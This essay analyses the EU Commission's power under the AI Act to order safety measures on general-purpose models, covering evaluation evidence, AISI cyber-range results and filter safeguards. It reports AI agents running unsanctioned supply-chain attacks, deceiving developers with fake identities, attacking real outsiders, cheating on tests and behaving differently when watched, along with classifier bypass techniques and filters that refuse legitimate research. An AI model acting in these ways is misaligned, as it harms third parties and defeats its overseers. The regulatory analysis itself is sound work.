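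The legal status of the July test matters less for a mitigation order than for a fine. To fine OpenAI for the attack, the Commission would have to prove that OpenAI broke a rule that applied at the time. It can issue an order under point (b) without proving an infringement, provided an evaluation raises serious concern about a model it can regulate now. If OpenAI has since released the model, or a later model with the same tendencies, the attack can serve as evidence of the risk even if the Act didn't apply when it happened. In Anthropic's case, Anadolu Agency reported that the models involved included Claude Opus 4.7, which was publicly available by June.

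If a company keeps a model off the market, the Commission might have to wait until the company releases it, unless the company's own use of the model brings it within the Act.

### Models that stay inside the company

This second route matters because companies often use a model for months before anyone else can. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Companies also use their models to help build more capable ones, so a dangerous internal model could have greater consequences than a public one.

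Article 2(1)(a) seems to leave such models out. It covers AI systems that a provider places on the market or "puts into service", which includes supply for the provider's own use in the EU, but for models it mentions only placing on the market. Pistillo argues in two steps that the Act still reaches them. First, a model needs tools, permissions and an interface to do useful work, and with these it becomes part of an AI system. Second, under recital 97, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, a model counts as placed on the market when the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

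Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes only if those processes aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. An AI agent that writes the code for a company's next commercial model would have trouble meeting the first condition. The Commission's guidelines also list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market.

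Pistillo cites a 1989 judgment, *Casa Fleischhandels*, in which the Court of Justice accepted that a recital can help to interpret a rule but added that it can't itself be one. This is a problem for an argument that depends so heavily on a recital. The use must also take place in the EU, and it's unclear what this means for an American developer whose main research team is in California. Pistillo suggests that use by staff in a European office could be enough.

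Article 2(6) also exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo defines such research using two tests from EU chemicals law, its scale and its purpose. A small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior would probably qualify, but a model that a company uses to improve its commercial products would not. The scale test is less convincing because some pure science is done on an enormous scale, and Pistillo himself cites the Large Hadron Collider.

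His argument works better for regular internal use than for the attack on Hugging Face, because he accepts that testing before internal deployment probably remains outside the Act. The Commission would have a reasonable case if OpenAI's staff in Europe were already using the same model for their work, but a weak one if the model existed only in the test.

### Old, open and modified models

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act's duties. Until then, the Commission can hardly use point (a) to demand compliance. Point (b) doesn't depend on a breach, so the Commission could arguably already use it for these models, but a provider would reply that the delay was meant to cover all the rules. The dispute may never arise, because companies replace their most capable models within months.

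Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, fall within the Commission's powers if they pose a systemic risk. In practice, the provider can add safeguards to the version on its own servers and stop offering the download, but it can't change or recall the copies that other people have made. An order is therefore most useful before the provider publishes the weights, but at that point the provider can argue that the model isn't yet on the market.

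Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power it took to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes far less, so the person who makes it dangerous will usually not be a provider whom the Commission can address under Article 93. The Commission could still address the original provider, but that provider may no longer control the copies.

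### Specialised models

A model can be dangerous and still fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divided a biological attack into seven steps. They judged that ESM3, a family of models that design proteins, could make four of them easier, including designing a pathogen and turning it into a weapon. They relied on the model's documentation, without laboratory tests, and acknowledge that other researchers doubt that such tools add much to the danger.

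The smallest version of ESM3 used about 10^24 operations in training, ten times the threshold for a general-purpose model. But it produces proteins, and another criterion in the Commission's guidelines is that a model produces language, images or video. The guidelines exclude, for instance, models built specifically to simulate physical systems.

The Act itself allows a broader reading. Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters as general-purpose if their developers trained them on large amounts of data using self-supervision at scale, and the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion. Annex XIII's criteria for identifying systemic risk mention biological sequences as a type of input and output. As Qureshi and colleagues point out, the guidelines aren't binding, so the Commission could broaden its interpretation without new legislation. It could then designate ESM3 as a model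 with systemic risk, even though ESM3's training compute is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

Designating ESM3 would carry a considerable legal risk. The Commission would have to stretch "significant generality" to cover a model that works only with proteins, and the provider could ask the Court of Justice to reject that reading. But without a designation, the Commission can't order mitigations for ESM3.

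### Products built on a model

A chatbot or agent built on a general-purpose model is an AI system, and Article 93 doesn't cover AI systems as such. If a company gives an agent access to its customers' bank accounts, the Commission can request safeguards from the provider of the underlying model, but it can't use Article 93 to make the company that built the agent remove that access.

Article 75 partly fills this gap. It originally let the AI Office supervise an AI system, with the powers of a national market surveillance authority, if the same company had developed both the system and the model. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the article in July 2026, began as a Commission proposal to make this supervision exclusive and extend it to AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office may therefore be able to act against OpenAI's or Anthropic's own agents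 under Article 75, as well as against the models under Article 93.

When different companies build the model and the agent, responsibility is harder to assign. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents complicate the division of work between national authorities and the AI Office and could delay intervention. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's computers because its model is good at hacking and a business customer gave it unrestricted internet access. The Commission could request better safeguards in the model, but only a national authority might be able to deal with the customer's product. The agent could move on to other computers while the two agreed who should act first.

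## What must an evaluation show before measures can be ordered?

Before making a mitigation order, the Commission needs evidence from its own evaluation that a model could plausibly cause large-scale harm in the EU. It doesn't have to prove that the harm will happen or that the provider has broken the law. But one alarming test result will rarely be enough, because a model that succeeds in a laboratory test may not cause harm outside the laboratory. Criminals may be unable to get the model, its safeguards may stop them, or real targets may be better defended than the test network.

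### How an evaluation begins

The two grounds for an evaluation are a compliance check and an investigation of systemic risks. Only the second is limited to models in the systemic-risk class, so a provider that disputes its model's classification could also dispute such an investigation.

Either kind of evaluation can support a mitigation order. Article 93 refers only to "the evaluation carried out in accordance with Article 92", so a compliance check that uncovers a danger would be enough.

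The same wording prevents the Commission from relying entirely on tests run by others. Results from a foreign government or the provider can prompt an evaluation and form part of its evidence, but the concern must arise from the evaluation itself. It is less clear whether the Commission has to run the model. According to the European Commission's text of Article 92, the Commission "may" request access to the model, which suggests that a review of existing reports could also count as an evaluation. A review would be faster, but the provider could argue that it was only a request for information, so the Commission should test the model if it expects a dispute.

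### What access the Commission can demand

The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code. The Implementing Regulation adds access to the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. The European Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and more. It may also set a minimum connection speed, which matters if it wants to run a test thousands of times.

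The Commission can learn different things from each kind of access. An interface lets it see what a customer can get the model to do. It can use the weights to check whether a little retraining removes the safeguards, and it can examine the hosting infrastructure to judge how easily a thief could copy the model. Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so the Commission would have trouble justifying a demand for the weights if it could answer its question through an interface.

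The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise the provider could learn the test questions and train the model to pass them. But some safeguards depend on logs, such as suspending customers whose activity looks suspicious. A test without logging may therefore make a model look less safe than it is in normal use. It also leaves the provider without its own record for contesting the results, so the Commission should keep a complete one.

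Giving evaluators access like an employee's would resemble an "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders work with a company's internal models, staff and documents over a long period. The European Commission has set questions for its January 2027 workshop on this approach, including how to settle disputes over an evaluation's scope and what evaluators may publish, so its methods for the most intrusive kind of testing are still at an early stage.

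### Who does the testing

If the Commission appoints independent experts instead of using its own staff, the Implementing Regulation lets it appoint members of the scientific panel directly, select others through an open call or from a standing list, or use a procurement procedure. In assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources. It must also consider any contracts with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months, including providers other than the one under evaluation.

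That last requirement is awkward, because many of the most experienced evaluators gained their experience working with developers. Even the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has announced partnerships with Microsoft and Google DeepMind. The Commission only has to take such relationships into account, so they don't automatically disqualify an expert, but a provider could object to them.

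A provider can send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert. The Commission may end the appointment if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria, but they will seldom prove this. The provider may have a better chance later, when it can argue that the expert's conflict of interest weakens the evidence behind the order.

The AI Office is also developing a scoring system for the external evaluators that providers use to meet their duties under Article 55. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal in July 2026, including how to score financial and managerial independence. The system doesn't apply to experts appointed under Article 92, but the Commission would find it hard to defend appointing someone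 who would fail it.

### How grave a risk, and how good the evidence?

"Serious" and "substantiated" are best read as separate requirements. "Serious" concerns how much harm the model could do and how likely that harm is, while "substantiated" concerns the evidence. An evaluation would therefore fall short if it described a frightening scenario without data, or if it had excellent data about only a minor fault.

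The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a small chance of a very large harm can be serious. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a model helps start an epidemic deserves more concern than a one-in-ten chance that it takes some shops' websites offline for an hour. By definition, a "systemic risk" has a significant impact on the EU market or society, so "serious" presumably requires something more. It probably excludes risks that are significant in theory but remote given existing safeguards.

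A "concern" requires less proof than a finding, so the Commission can act while experts still disagree about how large the danger is. But the Commission needs evidence about the particular model.

The threshold for a mitigation order is higher than the "reason to suspect" that the scientific panel needs for a qualified alert. A credible report that a model had broken into a company's network could be enough for an alert, even if nobody had reproduced the result. Before ordering mitigation, the Commission should reproduce the result, rule out obvious errors and consider the provider's explanation.

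Proving an infringement is harder in some ways, because the Commission must establish what the provider did and which duty it breached, and a well-founded concern isn't enough.

The Act doesn't give a number for acceptable risk. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that no major legal framework does, and that none provides a technical method for verifying that a system stays within such a limit. Aviation rules, by contrast, require that a critical function such as flight control fail no more than once in a billion operating hours. Levy and Perl want an authority to set an acceptable failure probability, and the conditions under which it applies, before anyone tests whether the system meets it.

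The order of those steps is the most useful part of their proposal. If the Commission chose its limit after seeing the results, the provider could accuse it of choosing a limit the model was bound to fail. The testing method is less suitable for mitigation orders, because it measures a system's accidental errors and isn't designed for deliberate attacks. Attackers look for the rare input that works, so an average failure rate can understate the danger.

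### From a test result to a concern

To get from a test to a systemic risk, the Commission has to answer five questions.

| Question | What would support a concern | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do something dangerous? | It repeatedly completes a realistic task | The test was too easy, or the model cheated |
| Would anyone use it that way, or would it act unprompted? | Criminals can get access, or the model attacks without instructions | Only vetted users have access, or the behaviour appears only in artificial tests |
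| Do the safeguards stop it? | The model still succeeds with its normal protections | Evaluators switched the protections off |
| Would success cause serious harm? | The test resembles real targets and methods | Defenders would notice, or attackers could do the same without the model |
| Could the harm spread across the EU? | Many organisations share the same weakness | Few targets are vulnerable, or they can be repaired quickly |

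Uncertainty accumulates from one question to the next. If each answer has an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is about 33% (0.8⁵). This helps a provider, which can focus its challenge on the weakest answer. But a 33% chance of grave harm would still be alarming, so the Commission can have a serious concern without being nearly certain of every answer.

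### Britain's tests of cyberattacks

Some of the best public evidence of dangerous capabilities comes from AISI's "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks where a model tries to carry out a complete attack. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step takeover of a company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

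Ten attempts are enough to show that the model can complete the range, but not how often. The true success rates reasonably consistent with 3 successes in 10 attempts run from 7% to 65% (the exact 95% interval). *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, so the doubling is weak evidence of progress. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence because no model had completed that range before.

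The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for triggering alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. To succeed, a model had to obtain an administrator account's password hash, which attackers can reuse as a credential. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

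On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two models had solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity range in every completed run. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. With 12 runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate extends down to 74%, which is still high. A median run with that model cost $168.

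This is strong evidence on the first question, with two reservations. The first is that a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so the test doesn't show that they could have broken in from outside. Their abilities could still be dangerous, because criminals sometimes get inside a network by other means, such as stolen passwords. The second is that the range had automated defences but no security team to watch for attacks and respond to them, as cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* notes.

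The Commission's greater difficulty is that AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI cautions that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, where the safeguards are engaged. Zero Energy would therefore justify an evaluation of both models but not, by itself, a mitigation order.

### Attacks that nobody asked for

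A model that attacks computers without being told to can be dangerous even if every user is honest. AISI tested for this before GPT-6 Astra's release by giving the model a security exercise and observing whether it attacked software outside the permitted area. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other AI models simulated the entire environment, so the attacks couldn't reach anyone. AISI switched off the filters that normally block attacks to see what the model would attempt without them.

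GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that others will install, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It still occasionally completed an attack after AISI had made the limits of the exercise explicit. It often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

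The comparison with older models makes these results more useful, because all three models took the same test. But an order would have to state the number of runs as well as the percentages. A rate of 29.2% could mean 7 attacks in 24 runs, with an exact confidence interval from 13% to 51%, or 292 in 1,000, with an interval from 26% to 32%.

According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have detected signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour. This could distort the result in either direction, since a model might attack more freely if it infers that nobody will get hurt, or behave better if it infers that it is being graded.

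An accident at AISI provides evidence without this problem. Agents working on a single security challenge took unsanctioned action on the live internet, against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters disabled. The runs included several models, so 10 in 122 isn't any one model's failure rate.

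Simon Willison, a software developer, found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters. He is right that the incident is weak evidence about a well-secured product. But the setup doesn't explain why the agents attacked outsiders when their task was to solve an exercise. The accident would support a concern by the Commission about the model's tendencies, and a provider would have to answer with evidence that its safeguards contain them.

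### Does a capable model help a beginner?

The model did the work itself in the cyber ranges, but in biology a person still has to handle the materials, so a model that answers difficult questions may not help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on this point, from a randomised trial with 153 novices. They attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other only the internet.

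The models made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed the core of the process. About 5.2% of the AI group completed it, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, or roughly four people compared with five. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but that difference was not statistically significant either. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 times (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 times.

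The trial would not substantiate a serious concern that these models enabled beginners to make a virus, but it doesn't prove that they were safe either. So few people completed the process that, by a standard calculation, a trial of this size could reliably detect a difference only if the AI group completed it more than three times as often as the control group. The trial also doesn't show what newer models can do, or how much a model would help a trained biologist, who needs less help with basic techniques.

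Still, the design is better than any of the cyber tests at showing what the model adds to the tools people already have. If the Commission relied on a biology quiz on which a model outscored experts, the provider could cite this trial to show that good answers don't necessarily lead to good laboratory work.

### How tests can mislead

Testing a model without safeguards shows what could happen if someone steals it or gets around its protections, so the results would support an order to secure the weights. To justify an order for better filters, the Commission needs tests with safeguards on, which show how the existing filters perform. For an open-weight model, the test without safeguards is often more realistic.

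Even with the safeguards on, an evaluation's result depends on how the evaluators phrase their requests. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in wording made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases. A filter that stops 40 versions of one request might not stop the next one, so the Commission should vary the wording and the method of attack.

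Models can also recognise when they are being tested. In one experiment, AISI put an agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide who was running it. The agent still identified AISI by name, identified the human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model that can do this could behave well only while evaluators are watching. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which it revised in September to clarify that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability. Access to the system's internal state might help the Commission detect such behaviour, so the Commission has good reason to request more than access through an interface.

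Evaluators may also fail to get the best performance out of a model, a problem known as weak elicitation. AISI found that raising an agent's computing limit changes both its measured capability and how fast the whole field seems to advance. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (units of text) on The Last Ones. A model may therefore fail a test only because the evaluators stopped it too early, and a determined criminal or hostile state could use more computing than they did.

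When a model cheats by getting the answer through a flaw in the test, its score overstates its skill at the intended task, although the cheating may be worrying in itself. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The Commission would therefore have to read the records of successful runs as well as count them.

Finally, a result means little without a baseline. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. A provider could cite such a comparison when objecting that an order binds only one company. But the test under Article 93 is whether a model poses a systemic risk, regardless of whether others do too, so the comparison is more relevant to whether the measure is proportionate.

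### Model M

Suppose the Commission evaluates Model M, which is available to the public. Its experts have the model attempt a simulated attack on a company network 40 times with its safeguards off and 40 times with them on. They also have results from 40 earlier runs of the model's predecessor with its safeguards on.

| Test | Successful attacks | Success rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
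| Model M, safeguards off | 12 of 40 | 30% | 16.6% to 46.5% |
| Model M, safeguards on | 3 of 40 | 7.5% | 1.6% to 20.4% |
| Predecessor, safeguards on | 2 of 40 | 5% | 0.6% to 16.9% |

These are Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come directly from the binomial distribution. For 12 successes, the lower limit is the success rate p at which 12 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(40, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(40 − k) = 0.025, for k from 12 to 40

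C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of 40. For the upper limit, the sum covers k = 0 to 12 instead. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and the conditions stay the same.

The Commission could confidently claim that Model M can complete this attack, since even the lower limit on its success rate without safeguards is about one in six. It could also claim that the safeguards help. If they made no difference, a gap as large as 12 successes against 3 would occur only about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). But the safeguards don't stop every attack, because three succeeded.

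The regulator could not claim that Model M is more dangerous than its predecessor. The two models had five successes between them, and three against two is the most even split possible. The experts would need almost 1,500 runs of each model to reliably distinguish true rates of 7.5% and 5%. They also never tested the predecessor with its safeguards off, so they can't tell whether Model M is better at hacking. The provider couldn't claim that the two models are equally safe either, because the intervals are wide enough to allow for a large difference.

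An attacker can try more than once. At a success rate of 7.5%, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 54% (1 − 0.925^10). Using the two ends of the interval, that chance ranges from 15% to 90%. The provider could answer that it suspends a user's account after the first suspicious attempt. That would be a good reply if the provider had evidence for it, and the Commission should test the claim with the monitoring switched on.

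Whether 7.5% is too high depends on the limit. If the Commission had decided in advance that no more than 1% of attacks should succeed with safeguards on, Model M would have failed, because its whole interval lies above 1%. With a limit of 5%, the test would have been inconclusive. Another 360 runs, for a total of 400, would narrow the interval to about 5% to 11% if the success rate stayed at 7.5%. At the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, 400 runs would cost about $67,000, so the Commission would have little excuse for relying on 40.

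But more runs can't make the simulated network more realistic. The test results alone would give the Commission good reason to continue its evaluation, but probably not enough to order safeguards. Its case would be much stronger if security specialists confirmed that many European hospitals or utilities had similar weaknesses, and if its experts showed that ordinary customers could repeat the three successful attacks without the provider stopping them. The Commission would then have a serious and substantiated concern, even if nobody had yet used Model M to attack a real network.

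## Which safeguards could be ordered, and how well do they work?

Article 93 doesn't limit the kind of safeguard the Commission can order, so an order could cover anything from a filter on a chatbot's answers to the locks on a data centre. The evidence that these safeguards work is strongest for filters, because their developers have paid people to attack them for thousands of hours and published the failure rates. There are few public figures on how well identity checks, monitoring and the protection of model weights work, so the Commission would have to run its own tests or rely on judgement.

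### The Code of Practice as a starting point

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives eight examples of safety mitigations. Four are common today: filtering the training data, filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and releasing it in stages or only to vetted users. The other four are tools that help outsiders reduce the risk, quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, ways of identifying and tracking AI agents, and "emerging" techniques such as making a model's reasoning visible. Some of these are still research topics. If the Commission ordered a quantitative guarantee for a large model today, the developer probably couldn't provide one.

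The Code also lists security measures, such as encrypting the weights and running models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments.

Following the Code is voluntary and isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. It is still the natural reference point, because the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. Most leading developers have signed the safety chapter and would struggle to argue that a measure from it is unworkable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Meta hasn't signed, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of Meta and its rivals with the Code's measures.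 The Commission could use this comparison to see what a company outside the Code already promises.

An order could also cover how a company is run, because the Code counts governance as a form of mitigation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the Code's four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Commission might, for example, order a provider to put a named manager in charge of cyber risk. The provider could reply that Article 93 covers only measures that change the model or its use, and the article's wording leaves this unclear.

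Experts have tended to favour measures that produce information. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures, and three stood out: sharing reports of incidents and security problems, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. None of the three makes a model safer by itself. These are opinions from 2024 rather than measurements, but they suggest that an order for a filter should come with an audit of the filter.

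### Filters on requests and answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. For instance, the model may explain the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. The researchers used a language model to generate example conversations from the list, then trained the classifiers on them. When a new threat appears, the developer can rewrite the list and retrain the classifiers.

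The researchers invited 405 people to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets around the safeguards on most questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of trying, nobody got answers to all ten dangerous questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. In automated tests with unfamiliar jailbreaks, a later version built for everyday use refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and needed 23.7% more computation to run. The system that went 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak is therefore not the one with the tolerable increases in refusals and computation.

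One tester seemed to succeed, but only because a bug let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier was triggered. The Commission should therefore test the product as customers receive it, because faults elsewhere in the service can undermine a good classifier.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two general weaknesses in the design. Attackers could break a request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer to look harmless on its own. The new design judges each answer together with the request. To save money, it runs a very cheap check of the model's internal activity on all exchanges and sends only about 5.5% of them to a more expensive classifier.

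| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier system | Test attempts | Serious flaws found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, requests and answers judged separately | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Requests and answers judged together | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| The same, in two stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the cheap internal check first | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

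A "serious flaw" here means an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. If the earlier system cost about as much as the one from 2025, the newest adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model (3.5% of 23.7%).

The saving is better established than the gain in safety. The newest system's flaw rate is about a quarter of the earlier system's, but if the two were equally strong, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about 15% of the time. That calculation also assumes the attempts were independent, which they weren't. Experts outside the paid testing programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that lacks the internal check. Cunningham and colleagues all work for Anthropic, which sells the models, although British and American government testers also attacked versions of the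 system.

Still, the filters slow attacks down, and the one serious flaw in the newest system took 30 hours to find. Getting past the filters may also make the model less capable. When the researchers applied two disguising techniques to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one technique and 32.3% with the other.

### What filters cost honest users

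A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over all traffic, so it can hide a much higher rate for the minority of people who ask a chatbot about viruses. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. By August it had rewritten the rules with help from experts and cut these diversions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). But the filter still blocks questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers can't use the model for their main work.

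Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that at least one of the model's safeguards intervenes in under 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, because a session may contain many requests and the safeguards cover several subjects.

Fable 5's filter for cyberattacks was also strict. According to Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AISI and others attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

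The public probably got little in return. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including other companies', could identify the same software flaws. It had also set the original filter to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and says the bypass let through only borderline requests. This is the company's account of its own failure, but other researchers can check the comparison with weaker models. If the comparison is right, the Commission should find out how much a jailbreak helps an attacker before it orders a fix.

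A developer can also monitor requests that might be harmful instead of blocking them. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how Anthropic decides whether to allow, monitor or block each kind of cyber request. Monitoring disrupts legitimate users less than blocking does, but it prevents harm only if the developer notices misuse in time.

A mitigation order should at least require developers to tell users when a safeguard has changed their answer, because a researcher who unknowingly gets a poor answer may rely on it. Anthropic originally planned to make Fable 5 less helpful on some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. It apologised after an outcry and made the intervention visible, as Willison reported.

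### Changing the model itself

Developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. This adds almost nothing to the running cost, but it is weak against a determined attacker. Without classifiers, the tested model refused only 14% of requests that people had designed to defeat refusals. It would have refused a far larger share of plainly worded requests, so refusal training is useful against careless or impulsive users. The Commission would rarely have reason to order it alone, because nearly every large provider already does it.

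Filtering the training data is a more thorough safeguard, because no wording of a prompt can extract knowledge that the model never acquired. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by removing biology texts that could help with weapons as well as medicine from language models' training data. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered models on general tasks but poorly on questions related to biological threats. They withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of retraining intended to restore the knowledge. However, the questions measured real weapons knowledge only indirectly, and a user can still paste a missing text into the conversation or let the model look it up.

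According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that undoing data filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing other safeguards. One of those studies, by Rathi and Radford, found that filtering lowered performance on the removed subject more in larger models. But the largest model they tested had 1.8 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about models big enough to pose a systemic risk.

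Some developers of biological models already filter their training data this way. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the open version of ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers then retrained Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its dangerous abilities. Nobody knows how capable Evo 2 would have been without the filter, so it is hard to say how much protection remained after the retraining.

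For the Commission, the main problem with data filtering is that a provider must do it before training, so applying it to an existing model means training that model again from the beginning. The Commission could more reasonably order filtering for the provider's next model. But Article 93 requires an evaluation that raises a concern, and the provider could object that the next model doesn't exist yet and so hasn't been evaluated.

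Filtering also takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. *The Effectiveness and Durability* mentions a training technique that produces two models, one with the dangerous ability for trusted users and one without it. If that technique proves as durable as filtering, it would suit a mitigation order better.

### Identity checks and staged release

Tiered access leaves the dangerous function in place and limits who can use it. In spring 2026, OpenAI began to emphasize verifying users over restricting the model, according to Digital Today. Its cybersecurity partners had complained that earlier models refused legitimate questions. The complaints continued, and in August OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted model for vetted defenders (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)).

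The access programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. The first, Daybreak Blue, offers general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to authorised defensive work, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* recommends it as the starting point for most defenders. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, their security skills and the work they want to do, and approval isn't automatic (OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*). According to OpenAI's help page, on at least some services approved users also have to switch on the reduced refusals themselves, or the standard safeguards still apply.

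OpenAI combined tiered access with a staged release for GPT-6 Astra. In September, it gave the model first to selected organisations in Daybreak and promised it to paying customers and developers within days. It kept the most powerful cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). Everyone else got a version that could review code for security flaws but not write programs to exploit them, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. These limits matter because Astra solved AISI's hardest attack simulation when its cyber safeguards were off.

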